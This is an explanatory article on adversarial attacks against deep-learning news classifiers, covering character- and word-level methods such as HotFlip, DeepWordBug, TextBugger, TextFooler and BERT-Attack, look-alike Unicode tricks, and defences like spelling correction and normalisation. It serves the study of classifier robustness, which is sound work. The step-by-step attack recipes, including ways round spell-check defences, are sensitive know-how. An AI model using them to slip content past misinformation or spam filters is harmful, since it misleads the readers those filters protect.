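# Adversarial attacks on deep learning news classifiers

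## What does a news classifier do, and what counts as an attack on it?

A news classifier is a neural network that takes the text of a news item and returns a label. A topic classifier assigns the item to one of a fixed set of subjects, such as sport or business. A misinformation detector labels a text or a claim as credible or not credible. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the text that makes the model return a wrong label without changing which label is correct. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the model under attack the victim model.

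### From article to label

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which may be characters, words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built a classifier that works on single characters. Its alphabet has 70 symbols, and each character becomes a vector of 70 numbers, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. The model ignores everything after the first 1,014 characters. Word-based classifiers look up each word in a table of vectors, each often 300 numbers long. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

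The network then condenses these vectors into one representation of the whole text. A convolutional network slides small filters along the text (seven characters wide in the first layer of Zhang and colleagues' model) and keeps the highest value each filter produces in each stretch. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), processes the tokens in order and updates a running summary. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a vector for each token that depends on all the tokens around it. It was first trained on a large body of unlabelled text, and researchers train it further on labelled news. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) describe the classifier as two functions, an encoder that turns the text into a single vector and a small classification head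 that turns the vector into a label. They suggest that attacks work because the encoder can produce very different vectors for two texts that differ by a word or so.

At the end of all three designs stands one raw score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model gives an article the scores 3 for World, 2 for science and technology, 1 for Sports and 0 for Business. The probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the model returns World. An attacker can change that result by lowering the World score by slightly more than one point, or by raising the science and technology score by as much, so the article can still resemble world news.

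A large language model can do the same job without training on labelled news. The user writes a prompt that lists the classes and asks for one of them. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, found that GPT-4o gave the official label to 89.4% of a sample from AG News, the standard test collection for topic classifiers. BERT models trained on AG News reach 94% to 95%.

### AG News and the other collections

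The AG News articles come from ComeToMyHead, an academic news search engine that has run since July 2004, according to the documentation for MindSpore, a machine-learning framework. Zhang and colleagues took the four largest categories from its corpus of 496,835 articles: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the same work, lists 81,456 World articles but only 41,194 on science and technology. To balance the classes, the researchers randomly drew 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600. They kept only the title and short description of each article. The average item is 43 words long, so changing four words alters almost a tenth of it.

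The labels are more debatable than the high accuracy figures suggest. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers to classify AG News items that their model had classified correctly. On the unaltered items, the median worker agreed with the official label 87.49% of the time. Some items plausibly fit several categories. For example, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reproduce an item about the US Congress passing a bill on space tourism, which could reasonably go under at least three of the four categories. An attack that changes the label on such an item has done less than one that gets a football report classified as business news, but both count as one success.

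The 2015 comparison also shows how much news classification depends on vocabulary. A plain statistical model using weighted counts of word sequences up to five words long misclassified 7.64% of AG News, while the LSTM misclassified 13.94% and the best convolutional network 8.55%. If a model can classify news this well from word counts alone, an attacker may be able to cause many errors by replacing the few most telling words.

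Zhang and colleagues built a Chinese counterpart, Sogou News, from a corpus of 2.9 million articles. It has five classes (sports, finance, entertainment, automobile and technology), each with 90,000 training and 12,000 test items. They labelled the articles by their web addresses and converted the text to Pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters, so that models designed for English could process it. For misinformation, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used a set from the Fake News Challenge on the competition site Kaggle, with 18,800 training and 2,000 test articles. These average 885 words, about twenty times the length of an AG News item. All three of the paper's classifiers scored 99.9% on the test set. Judging truth is harder than that score suggests, so the real and fake articles probably also differ in source or style.

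### A formal definition

Let f be the classifier, x the original article and y its correct label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

- f(x) = y, so the model was right to begin with;
- f(x′) ≠ y, so it is now wrong;
- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the distance between the two texts stays within a limit ε;
- the correct label of x′ is still y.

The distance d can be the number of changed characters or words. It can also measure difference in meaning, in which case authors usually set a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) convert both texts into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder and require a similarity of at least 0.84, where 1 is the maximum.

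A computer can check the first three conditions, but the fourth needs human judgement. Attack programs are built on the assumption that a small distance guarantees it, which is not always true. Meaning can also change without changing the correct label. One of Singh and colleagues' attacks replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in the space tourism item. The topic stayed the same, but the report now contains a factual error, which might well change the correct label if the victim were a misinformation detector. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example of the opposite, in which swapping "wherefore" and "why" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. Researchers disagree about how many published adversarial examples meet the fourth condition. *BERT is Robust!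 A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) argues that BERT withstands synonym attacks far better once the similarity limits are tighter.

### From images to text

Adversarial attacks on deep learning began with image classifiers, which Szegedy and colleagues first attacked in 2013, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019). In the best-known example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after an attacker adds noise too faint to notice. This works because pixel values are continuous. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, and then changes every value slightly in that direction.

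Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) applied the image method to a description of a Suzuki motorcycle. The label changed from means of transportation to company, but the text became unreadable. They therefore used the gradient only to find influential phrases, then inserted, modified or removed phrases by hand. Inserting the word "historic" into a description of Uganda's stock exchange changed its label from company (99.7% confidence) to building (88.6%).

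That paper, from April 2017, was among the first to fool deep text classifiers, although attacks on simpler spam filters go back to 2004. Its topic examples were encyclopedia entries. In July, *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) presented a method that deletes, replaces or adds salient words. HotFlip extended these attacks to AG News in December by changing single letters. A month later, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) showed that misspellings can fool a model even when the attacker cannot see inside it. Over eight datasets, the method cut the accuracy of a word-based LSTM by 68% on average and a character-based convolutional network by 48%.

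Every change to a text is visible, so changes to text cannot be imperceptible in the way that changes to an image can. Morris and colleagues instead use four kinds of constraint: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and give a reader no reason to suspect tampering. Which of these apply depends on the setting. For example, a misspelling that passes unnoticed in a social media post would look odd in a news agency report.

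Because text is discrete, the attack is also a search problem. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 43-word news item with ten substitutes per word has about 6 × 10^44. No attacker can try them all, so every practical attack relies on a shortcut for choosing which words to change, and how good the shortcut can be depends on what the attacker knows.

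### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker with full access to the model (a white-box attacker) can compute gradients. HotFlip uses them to estimate the best single letter to change, which takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attacker without that access has to submit texts and study the model's outputs. In a score-based attack, the outputs include the model's confidence in each class, so the attacker can delete a word and judge how much it matters by how far the confidence falls. In a hard-label attack, the model returns only the chosen class, and most queries reveal little because the label stays the same. Guo and colleagues consider this the realistic case, since most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores. They add that queries cost money and that a stream of near-identical texts may expose the attacker, so they treat the query budget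 (the number of times the attacker may submit a text) as part of the problem.

A transfer attack needs the least access to the victim model. The attacker builds the altered text on other models, called surrogates, then tries it on the victim, hoping it will make the same mistake. *SEP-Attack* (2026) applies this type of attack to large language models, including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, on AG News.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class, which is harder when there are four to choose from. This distinction disappears for a misinformation detector with two labels. The direction of the error matters instead, because getting a false story accepted as credible serves a different purpose from getting a true one blocked. These are all evasion attacks, which don't change the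 trained model. Xu and colleagues separate them from poisoning attacks, which plant false examples in the training data. The official US taxonomy, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of those correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Meng and colleagues leave out the texts that the model got wrong anyway, because otherwise a poor classifier would seem easier to attack than it is. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has run:

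after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A classifier with 93% clean accuracy classifies 930 of 1,000 articles correctly. An attack with a 60% success rate flips 558 of these and leaves 372, so after-attack accuracy is 37.2%. Dividing the 558 by all 1,000 articles would instead give a success rate of 55.8%, so it helps to check which denominator a paper uses.

The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changes. For example, replacing five words in a 43-word item gives a rate of 11.6%. Li and colleagues compute it by comparing the original and altered texts position by position. This works for replacements but not for insertions, because an inserted word shifts every word after it. Most papers also report the average number of queries and a similarity score.

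These figures are hard to interpret on their own. TextFooler, a score-based attack by Jin and colleagues that swaps words for near-synonyms, is now a common basis for comparison, and several groups have run it against BERT on AG News. The success rate given below for Jin and colleagues is calculated from their accuracy figures, 94.2% before the attack and 12.5% after it.

| Experiment | Limits on the attack | Average share of words changed | Success rate |
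|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | no cap on words changed or on queries (average 357) | 22.0% | 86.7% |
| Li and colleagues | at most 30% of words; at most 50 queries per word of text | not reported | 79.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | at most 300 queries | 14.4% | 55.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | at most 200 queries | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | at most 100 queries | 6.3% | 16.1% |

The success rate ranges from 16% to 87%, even though the attack, the type of model and the test collection are the same in every row. The low end is not surprising, because TextFooler uses one query per word just to rank the words by importance. On an item of average length, a budget of 100 queries therefore leaves fewer than 60 for trying replacements.

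A generous limit on changes can distort the comparison even more. With the same 100 queries, the hard-label attacks that Guo and colleagues tested succeeded 78% of the time, nearly five times as often as TextFooler, although they receive less information. These attacks first replace words at random until the label flips, then try to repair the text. Depending on the method, the finished examples differed from the originals in 14% to 39% of their words.

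This has misled researchers about which methods are better. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, but TextFooler also accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often. Yoo and colleagues conclude that any comparison must hold both the permitted changes and the query budget constant.

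Claims about defences need the same caution. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a text-retrieval model before and after training on attacked texts. The training seemed to cut the attack's success rate sharply when the attack budget was small, but much of that advantage disappeared with twice as many candidate texts and four times as many search steps.

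## Can a few changed characters move an article to another topic?

Changing a single letter is sometimes enough to move an article to another topic. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, their classifier labelled a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as World with 57% confidence. When they replaced the last letter of "mood" with a capital P, the label became Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. The classifier's initial confidence was low for this item, and most items take several changes.

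### How HotFlip chooses a letter

HotFlip, the attack behind this example, dates from 2017 and needs full access to the model it attacks. The classifier receives each character as a vector of zeros with a single 1, so replacing character a with character b means adding a vector with −1 in a's position and +1 in b's.

The attacker wants the swap that most increases the loss J, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. In the Soweto example, the loss rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0. HotFlip estimates the increase from swapping a for b at position i as

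ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

where x_i(b) is the entry for character b at position i. The first term is the rate at which the loss rises as b's entry grows, and the second is the same rate for a, which the swap removes. A single backward pass through the network gives all these rates at once. A 280-character item with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 19,320 possible swaps, and the program can compare them all by subtraction instead of running the classifier on each.

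The estimate is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one, and swaps also affect each other. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each change and combines changes by beam search. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, extends each by one more change, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this until the label flips or it reaches the limit on changes. With a limit of 28 changes, this takes roughly 280 forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every candidate would take more than five million forward passes.

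Inserting or deleting a letter shifts every later letter in the word by one place, so HotFlip treats each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. It divides the estimated effect by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, to make it comparable with that of a single swap. It also rejects any change that produces another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to alter the meaning.

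Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change up to 10% of an item's characters. It made the classifier choose the wrong topic for more than 90% of the AG News items, even when the researchers counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. With a 50% threshold, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about 12 in a 280-character item. Crowd workers classified the altered items almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%).

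For comparison, the researchers adapted an earlier attack that replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They made it stronger by allowing any character as a replacement, but it still made random changes without using gradients. It did much less damage than HotFlip, although the researchers show the difference only as curves on a graph.

### Ranking words without gradients

DeepWordBug, the 2018 attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the model's confidence scores. It first ranks the words by their effect on the prediction. The simplest of its four rankings replaces one word at a time with a marker for "unknown" and measures how far the confidence F falls:

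score(w_i) = F(w_1, …, w_i, …, w_n) − F(w_1, …, unknown, …, w_n)

The other rankings suit recurrent networks, which process words in order. One of these rankings compares the model's confidence just before and just after it reads a word. The attack then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. "Computer" might become "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer".

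The ranking strongly affects how far accuracy falls. Changing up to 30 characters in random places lowered a character-based convolutional network's accuracy on AG News from 90.0% to 82.4%, while DeepWordBug lowered it to 30.8% with the same limit. A method that ranked characters by the size of their gradients lowered it to 62.3%.

DeepWordBug cut a word-based LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, but the test allowed large changes to the text. The attack could make up to 30 edits, each misspelling a different word. The average item has only about 40 words, so the attack could misspell three quarters of a typical item.

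Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, refined the approach. Their attack measures a word's importance by deleting it. In longer texts it first ranks the sentences, by having the model classify each one separately. It then tries five edits on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most:

- inserting a space
- deleting a letter
- swapping two neighbouring letters
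- replacing a letter with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour
- replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning

In 2018, TextBugger changed 1.2% of the words in film reviews that Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier had classified correctly, and the classifier then misclassified every one of those reviews. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words and succeeded on 68.1% of the reviews.

These attacks succeed less often on news. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran TextBugger and DeepWordBug against BERT on AG News, with success rates of 50.9% and 60.5%. One likely reason is that a review's verdict often depends on a few words such as "terrible", while many words in a news item point to its topic.

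An attacker can also train a neural network to make the changes. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, rewarded a text generator for lowering the classifier's confidence while staying close to the original text. The generator's mix of misspellings and paraphrases reduced a character-based network's accuracy on AG News from 89% to about 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four classes.

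### Why a misspelling works

A word-based classifier has a fixed dictionary and gives every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. Gao and colleagues point out that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. Almost any misspelling therefore turns a word into "unknown", even though a reader can still recognise it. Expanding the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference.

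BERT splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. Its vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and common words such as "soldiers" have their own. If someone types "soldsers", the tokenizer finds the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the remainder. The result may be "sold", "ser" and "s". The model then receives a word that suits business news and two fragments that carry little information about the topic, instead of a word typical of world news. The surrounding words still indicate the topic, so one such split may not change the prediction for a clear-cut article.

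A character-based model can compute a vector for any string, but a small change may move that vector close to the wrong words. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' classifier, the nearest neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", were "moral" and "coral".

Vijayaraghavan and Roy consider character-based models less vulnerable than word-based ones because they can handle misspellings, while Ebrahimi and colleagues think their sensitivity to small changes makes them more vulnerable. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's results don't allow a direct comparison, because they tested their word-based model on film reviews and their character-based model on news. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds on AG News, and the character-based model did only modestly better (30.8% against 21.3%).

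### Five characters or fewer

In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested how much a few changed characters could harm the predictions of a character-based convolutional network with 90.09% accuracy on AG News. Greedy Attack blanks out each character in turn and selects the five whose absence hurts the prediction most. It then tries every symbol of the alphabet in each of those places. This takes about 625 queries for a 280-character item.

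Gumbel Attack trains a separate network in advance to predict which characters to change and what to replace them with, so altering a new text takes very little time. It succeeds less often, and its usual training procedure needs the target classifier's gradients.

After Greedy Attack changed five characters, the model's new label matched its original one no more often than a random choice would. This measure differs slightly from after-attack accuracy because it includes items the model misclassified before the attack.

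Five character changes are enough to make a word unreadable. In an item on the Abu Ghraib prison hearings, the attack changed one letter of "soldiers" and used the other four changes on what was evidently "Iraqi", leaving a jumble of backslashes and stray letters. The classifier then labeled the item Sci/Tech instead of World. Crowd workers classified the altered items about as well as the originals, probably because the rest of the text still showed the topic. However, an editor would notice the damage at once.

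BERT is also vulnerable to changes to a few characters. Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, tests every character and every gap between characters by putting a space there and measuring the effect. It tries all possible characters in the most sensitive places, makes the most damaging change and ranks the places again. On AG News, it succeeded against BERT 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits, and against RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, 96.9% of the time.

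Searching this thoroughly takes many queries. A 280-character item has 561 places to check before each edit, so ranking the places alone takes about 2,000 queries for a typical success. Trying out characters in the most sensitive places adds many more, bringing the total far above the 100 to 300 queries that Guo and colleagues allowed in their tests. The attack also needs confidence scores.

### What spelling correction repairs

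The obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classification. Gao and colleagues put a simple autocorrect program in front of an LSTM whose accuracy on clean text was 88.45%, which matches that of one of their AG News models. The attack could again make up to 30 edits.

| Change to each selected word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with autocorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.3% | 82.1% |
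| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| One letter replaced | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| One letter deleted | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Two letters replaced | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.3% | 33.7% |

The program repaired most inserted letters but few double deletions, which leave less of the word to work from. Words with two missing letters are also harder for people to read, which is a drawback for the attacker. News is also difficult to correct because it contains many names that a dictionary may lack. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the broadcaster Sirius became "Skrius", and a program can't restore that name if its dictionary doesn't include it.

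A better spelling checker that considered context reduced TextBugger's success against Amazon's sentiment service from 100% to 20.8%. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, because these are correctly spelled words.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that such results depend on unrealistic restrictions on the attacker. Some correction systems, for example, are designed on the assumption that attackers won't add or remove spaces. An added space can split a word into two strings, which a word-by-word corrector would treat separately. The researchers found that lifting one restriction could raise the attack success rate against a protected model from 0.96% to 98.09%.

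### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store each character as a Unicode number, and characters with different numbers can look the same, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". A word with a Cyrillic letter in it looks normal on screen, but the tokenizer treats it as misspelled. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, can split a word without leaving a gap. Control characters intended for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts can make text appear in a different order from how it is stored.

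Cruder look-alikes are visible but easy to overlook. When Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark suspicious words in texts altered by TextBugger, the workers found 30.1% of the changes. They sometimes noticed a zero in place of an "o", but rarely a "1" in place of an "l".

Character normalisation, which converts different forms of a character into one standard form, handles many of these changes better than spelling correction does, but no single step covers them all. Unicode's standard compatibility normalisation turns full-width and decorative letters into ordinary ones, but leaves Cyrillic letters as they are. Replacing those requires a separate table of look-alikes, and the software must avoid altering genuine Russian words. Deleting invisible characters is simpler in English, but Persian spelling needs some of them.

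Training a model to handle typing errors does not replace this step. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) studied a BERT spam filter trained on messages with a limited set of alterations. The paper separates look-alikes and reordering from ordinary typing errors because the first two depend on how text is encoded or displayed. It concludes that the training data would need to include at least one attack of this kind to close the gap in protection.

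### Chinese, Tibetan and Arabic

What counts as a small change depends on the writing system. HotFlip's approach takes a lot of computation in Chinese because each character has thousands of possible replacements. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) limited the replacements to characters that look or sound like the original. In a headline about what could attract "our overseas students", they replaced 什 with 甚 in the word for "what". The substitution is common and keeps the same pronunciation, but it made a Chinese BERT model reclassify the headline from education to entertainment news.

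On the 14-category THUNews collection, such replacements made the model misclassify articles 96.6% of the time when the attacker had full access to it, and 52.3% of the time when the attacker worked on a copy trained to imitate it. They changed about a fifth of the characters, far more than in the headline above. When the attack could also use words of similar meaning, it succeeded 99.0% of the time with 15.1% of characters changed. Human accuracy on a sample from this broader attack fell only slightly, from 94.0% to 93.7%. Checking for invalid characters would not catch the replacements, because each is a real Chinese character.

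In Tibetan, the natural unit to change is the syllable, which is larger than a letter and often smaller than a word. In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024) replaced syllables with others that had similar vectors. On news titles, which average 16 syllables, accuracy fell by 36.5 percentage points for one model and 34.3 for a larger one. The paper reports success rates of about 75%, but it counts any change of label as a success, even if the model's first label was wrong. Among titles the models first classified correctly, the attack would succeed about half the time.

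Similar vectors do not guarantee similar meanings, so some altered titles may not mean the same as the originals. *TSCheater* (2024) criticises earlier Tibetan attacks for overestimating the quality of their texts. It uses syllables that look alike instead, and has humans proofread its test collection.

Normalisation has limits in Arabic. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) inserted diacritics, the small marks that indicate vowels, into tweets. This reduced the accuracy of some sentiment classifiers by 92%. The original tweets had no diacritics, so deleting them all would have undone the attack. In texts that already contained diacritics, deleting them would remove information, because a different vowel mark can change the meaning of an Arabic word.

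## How do word-replacement attacks work, and which articles do they flip?

Word-replacement attacks swap words in a news item for other real words, usually close in meaning, until the classifier changes its label. A spelling corrector can't undo these swaps because the new words are spelled correctly. Most of these attacks are score-based. TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, is a good starting point because many other attacks differ from it in just one or two steps.

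### The TextFooler recipe

TextFooler begins by finding the words that the label depends on most. Like TextBugger, it deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct class falls. Let F_Y(X) be the classifier's confidence in the correct class Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the same text without the word w. If the label survives the deletion, the word's importance is

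I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another class Z, TextFooler adds the confidence that Z has gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The extra term pushes such words towards the top of the list. The attack then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler looks for a substitute:

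1. It fetches up to 50 of the nearest words from a table of word vectors specially adjusted for finding synonyms. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
2. It keeps only the candidates with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the whole text before and after, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates that lower the similarity too far drop out.
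4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence in the correct class most and moves on to the next word.

This search is greedy, so the attack never reconsiders an earlier replacement. Greedy search saves queries, but it can miss pairs of replacements that work only in combination.

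### A business headline under attack

Take an invented headline, "Chipmaker shares fall after weak sales forecast". Suppose a classifier gives it a probability of 0.80 for Business, 0.15 for Sci/Tech, 0.04 for World and 0.01 for Sports. Deleting each word might have these effects:

| Deleted word | Business | Sci/Tech | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| shares | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| sales | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
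| forecast | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| fall | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| weak | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| after | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Chipmaker | 0.94 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

Deleting "shares" flips the label, so the word's score combines the 0.38 lost by Business and the 0.36 gained by Sci/Tech. "Chipmaker" has a negative score because it pulls the headline towards Sci/Tech. "After" is excluded because it is a stop word.

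The attack starts with "shares". The part-of-speech check rejects "shared", and the similarity check rejects "portions". Of the two remaining candidates, "stocks" leaves the Business score at 0.78 and "stakes" lowers it to 0.64. Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "stakes", which gives the lower score. The best candidate for "sales" is "sale", which lowers Business to 0.52, with Sci/Tech at 0.41. Two candidates for "forecast" flip the label to Sci/Tech. "Prediction" gives Business 0.41 and Sci/Tech 0.52, while "projection" gives 0.44 and 0.49. TextFooler picks whichever keeps the text closer to the original, even if it flips the label by a narrower margin. Suppose this is "projection".

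The result is "Chipmaker stakes fall after weak sale projection", which the classifier now labels Sci/Tech. The attack changed three of the seven words, and the headline reads awkwardly, but it is still about a company's share price.

The attack depends heavily on ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of the text in AG News articles (22%) but chose the words at random, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 80.8%. Targeting the most important words cut it to 12.5%.

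### Variations on the recipe

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), also from 2019, changes both the ranking and the source of substitutes. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. PWWS finds the best synonym for every word before it decides where to start. It then ranks the words by

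H(w_i) = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

Here S_i is the fall in the classifier's confidence when an "unknown" marker replaces the word, and ΔP_i is the fall when the word is replaced by the synonym that lowers confidence most. Softmax turns the S values into weights. ΔP_i is useful because a word can be very important to the classifier and still have no synonym that lowers its confidence.

PWWS treats names differently, replacing each with another of the same type, such as a place with a place. It chooses the most frequent name of that type that never appears in articles of the correct class. In a sports report, for example, the new place name would be one that occurs only in other kinds of news. This removes a clue to the correct topic and may add a clue to a wrong one.

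PWWS's word ordering reduced the number of words replaced more than it increased the number of successful attacks. Against a word-based convolutional network, PWWS cut accuracy on AG News from 90.6% to 56.7% and replaced 16.8% of the words. Replacing words from beginning to end, with the same choice of synonyms, cut accuracy to 60.7% and replaced 20.3% of the words.

Synonym lists and word vectors both ignore the surrounding sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of a restaurant review that calls the service "poor", for which a synonym list might suggest "broke". BAE uses BERT to propose substitutes. BERT was originally trained to fill in hidden words, so its suggestions usually fit the grammar and context. They can still change the meaning: for "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad". BAE therefore also checks sentence similarity and, for replacements, part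 of speech. It has four modes: replace a word, insert a word beside it, do either, or do both.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea but leaves the original word visible while BERT suggests replacements. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence favours "cat" over "dog". Leaving the word visible tends to keep the suggestions closer to it. This also saves time, because a single pass through BERT produces candidates for every position. The attack filters out antonyms when the victim model classifies sentiment, but not when it classifies topics. Replacing "rose" with "fell" in a report on share prices doesn't change the report's topic, but it reverses the facts.

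*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which can replace a word, insert one anywhere or merge two neighbouring words into one. A language model related to BERT supplies the new words. CLARE first finds the most damaging action at each position, then applies these actions in order, starting with the most damaging. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE instead rank each word by how much the classifier's output changes when it is removed, regardless of what replaces it.

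In one of the paper's examples, a news item described talks between the phone company Sprint and Qualcomm about a network for delivering live television to phones. CLARE changed the item's label from Sci/Tech to Business by replacing "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm" and "live" with "cable". TextFooler needed five replacements for the same item, including "viva" for "live".

### Moving towards the boundary

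Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed an attacker with full access to the model. The classifier's vector for an article is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a boundary separates the points that receive different labels. The attack selects the most important word, then calculates the nearest point b on the boundary from the article's current point v. It tries each WordNet synonym, which moves the article to a new point v′, and measures the progress towards the boundary:

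progress = (v′ − v) · (b − v) / ‖b − v‖

The attack keeps the synonym that moves the article furthest toward the classifier's decision boundary. It then redoes its calculations for the next word, and continues until the article crosses the boundary.

Replacing a single word can change an article's label, even when the classifier is highly confident. In an item headed "Convicted spammer gets nine years in slammer", the attack replaced "slammer" with "jailhouse". The classifier's confidence in Sci/Tech fell from 99.8% to 8.7%, and the label became Business. In a report on the execution of a man who had murdered eight schoolchildren in Osaka, replacing "killer" with "slayer" lowered the confidence in World from 98.2% to 1.6% and changed the label to Sports. The researchers chose striking examples, however, and most items took more than one change.

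### Success rates on AG News

The table gives the results that each attack's developers published for AG News. Where they reported only accuracy before and after the attack, the success rate is calculated from those figures. GAversary, in the last row, is a recent attack described below.

| Attack | Victim model | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word-based convolutional network | 98.4% | 15.2% |
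| TextFooler | LSTM | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| TextFooler | BERT | 86.7% | 22.0% |
| PWWS | word-based convolutional network | 37.4% | 16.8% |
| PWWS | character-based convolutional network | 37.2% | 18.9% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| CLARE | BERT | 79.1% | 6.1% |
| Geometry-based attack | word-based convolutional network | 86.5% | 16.3% |
| Geometry-based attack | LSTM | 87.1% | 14.9% |
| GAversary (2026) | BERT | 23.1% | 12.3% |

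BAE is missing because Garg and Ramakrishnan did not test it on AG News. Their tests covered reviews, opinions and types of question.

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The clearest example is PWWS, which succeeded 37% of the time when its developers, Ren and colleagues, ran it against their convolutional network, but 86% of the time when Meng and Wattenhofer ran it against theirs. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports a 57% success rate against BERT, which usually resists these attacks better than a convolutional network does. The original 37% therefore looks unusually low, perhaps because of the particular models Ren and colleagues trained.

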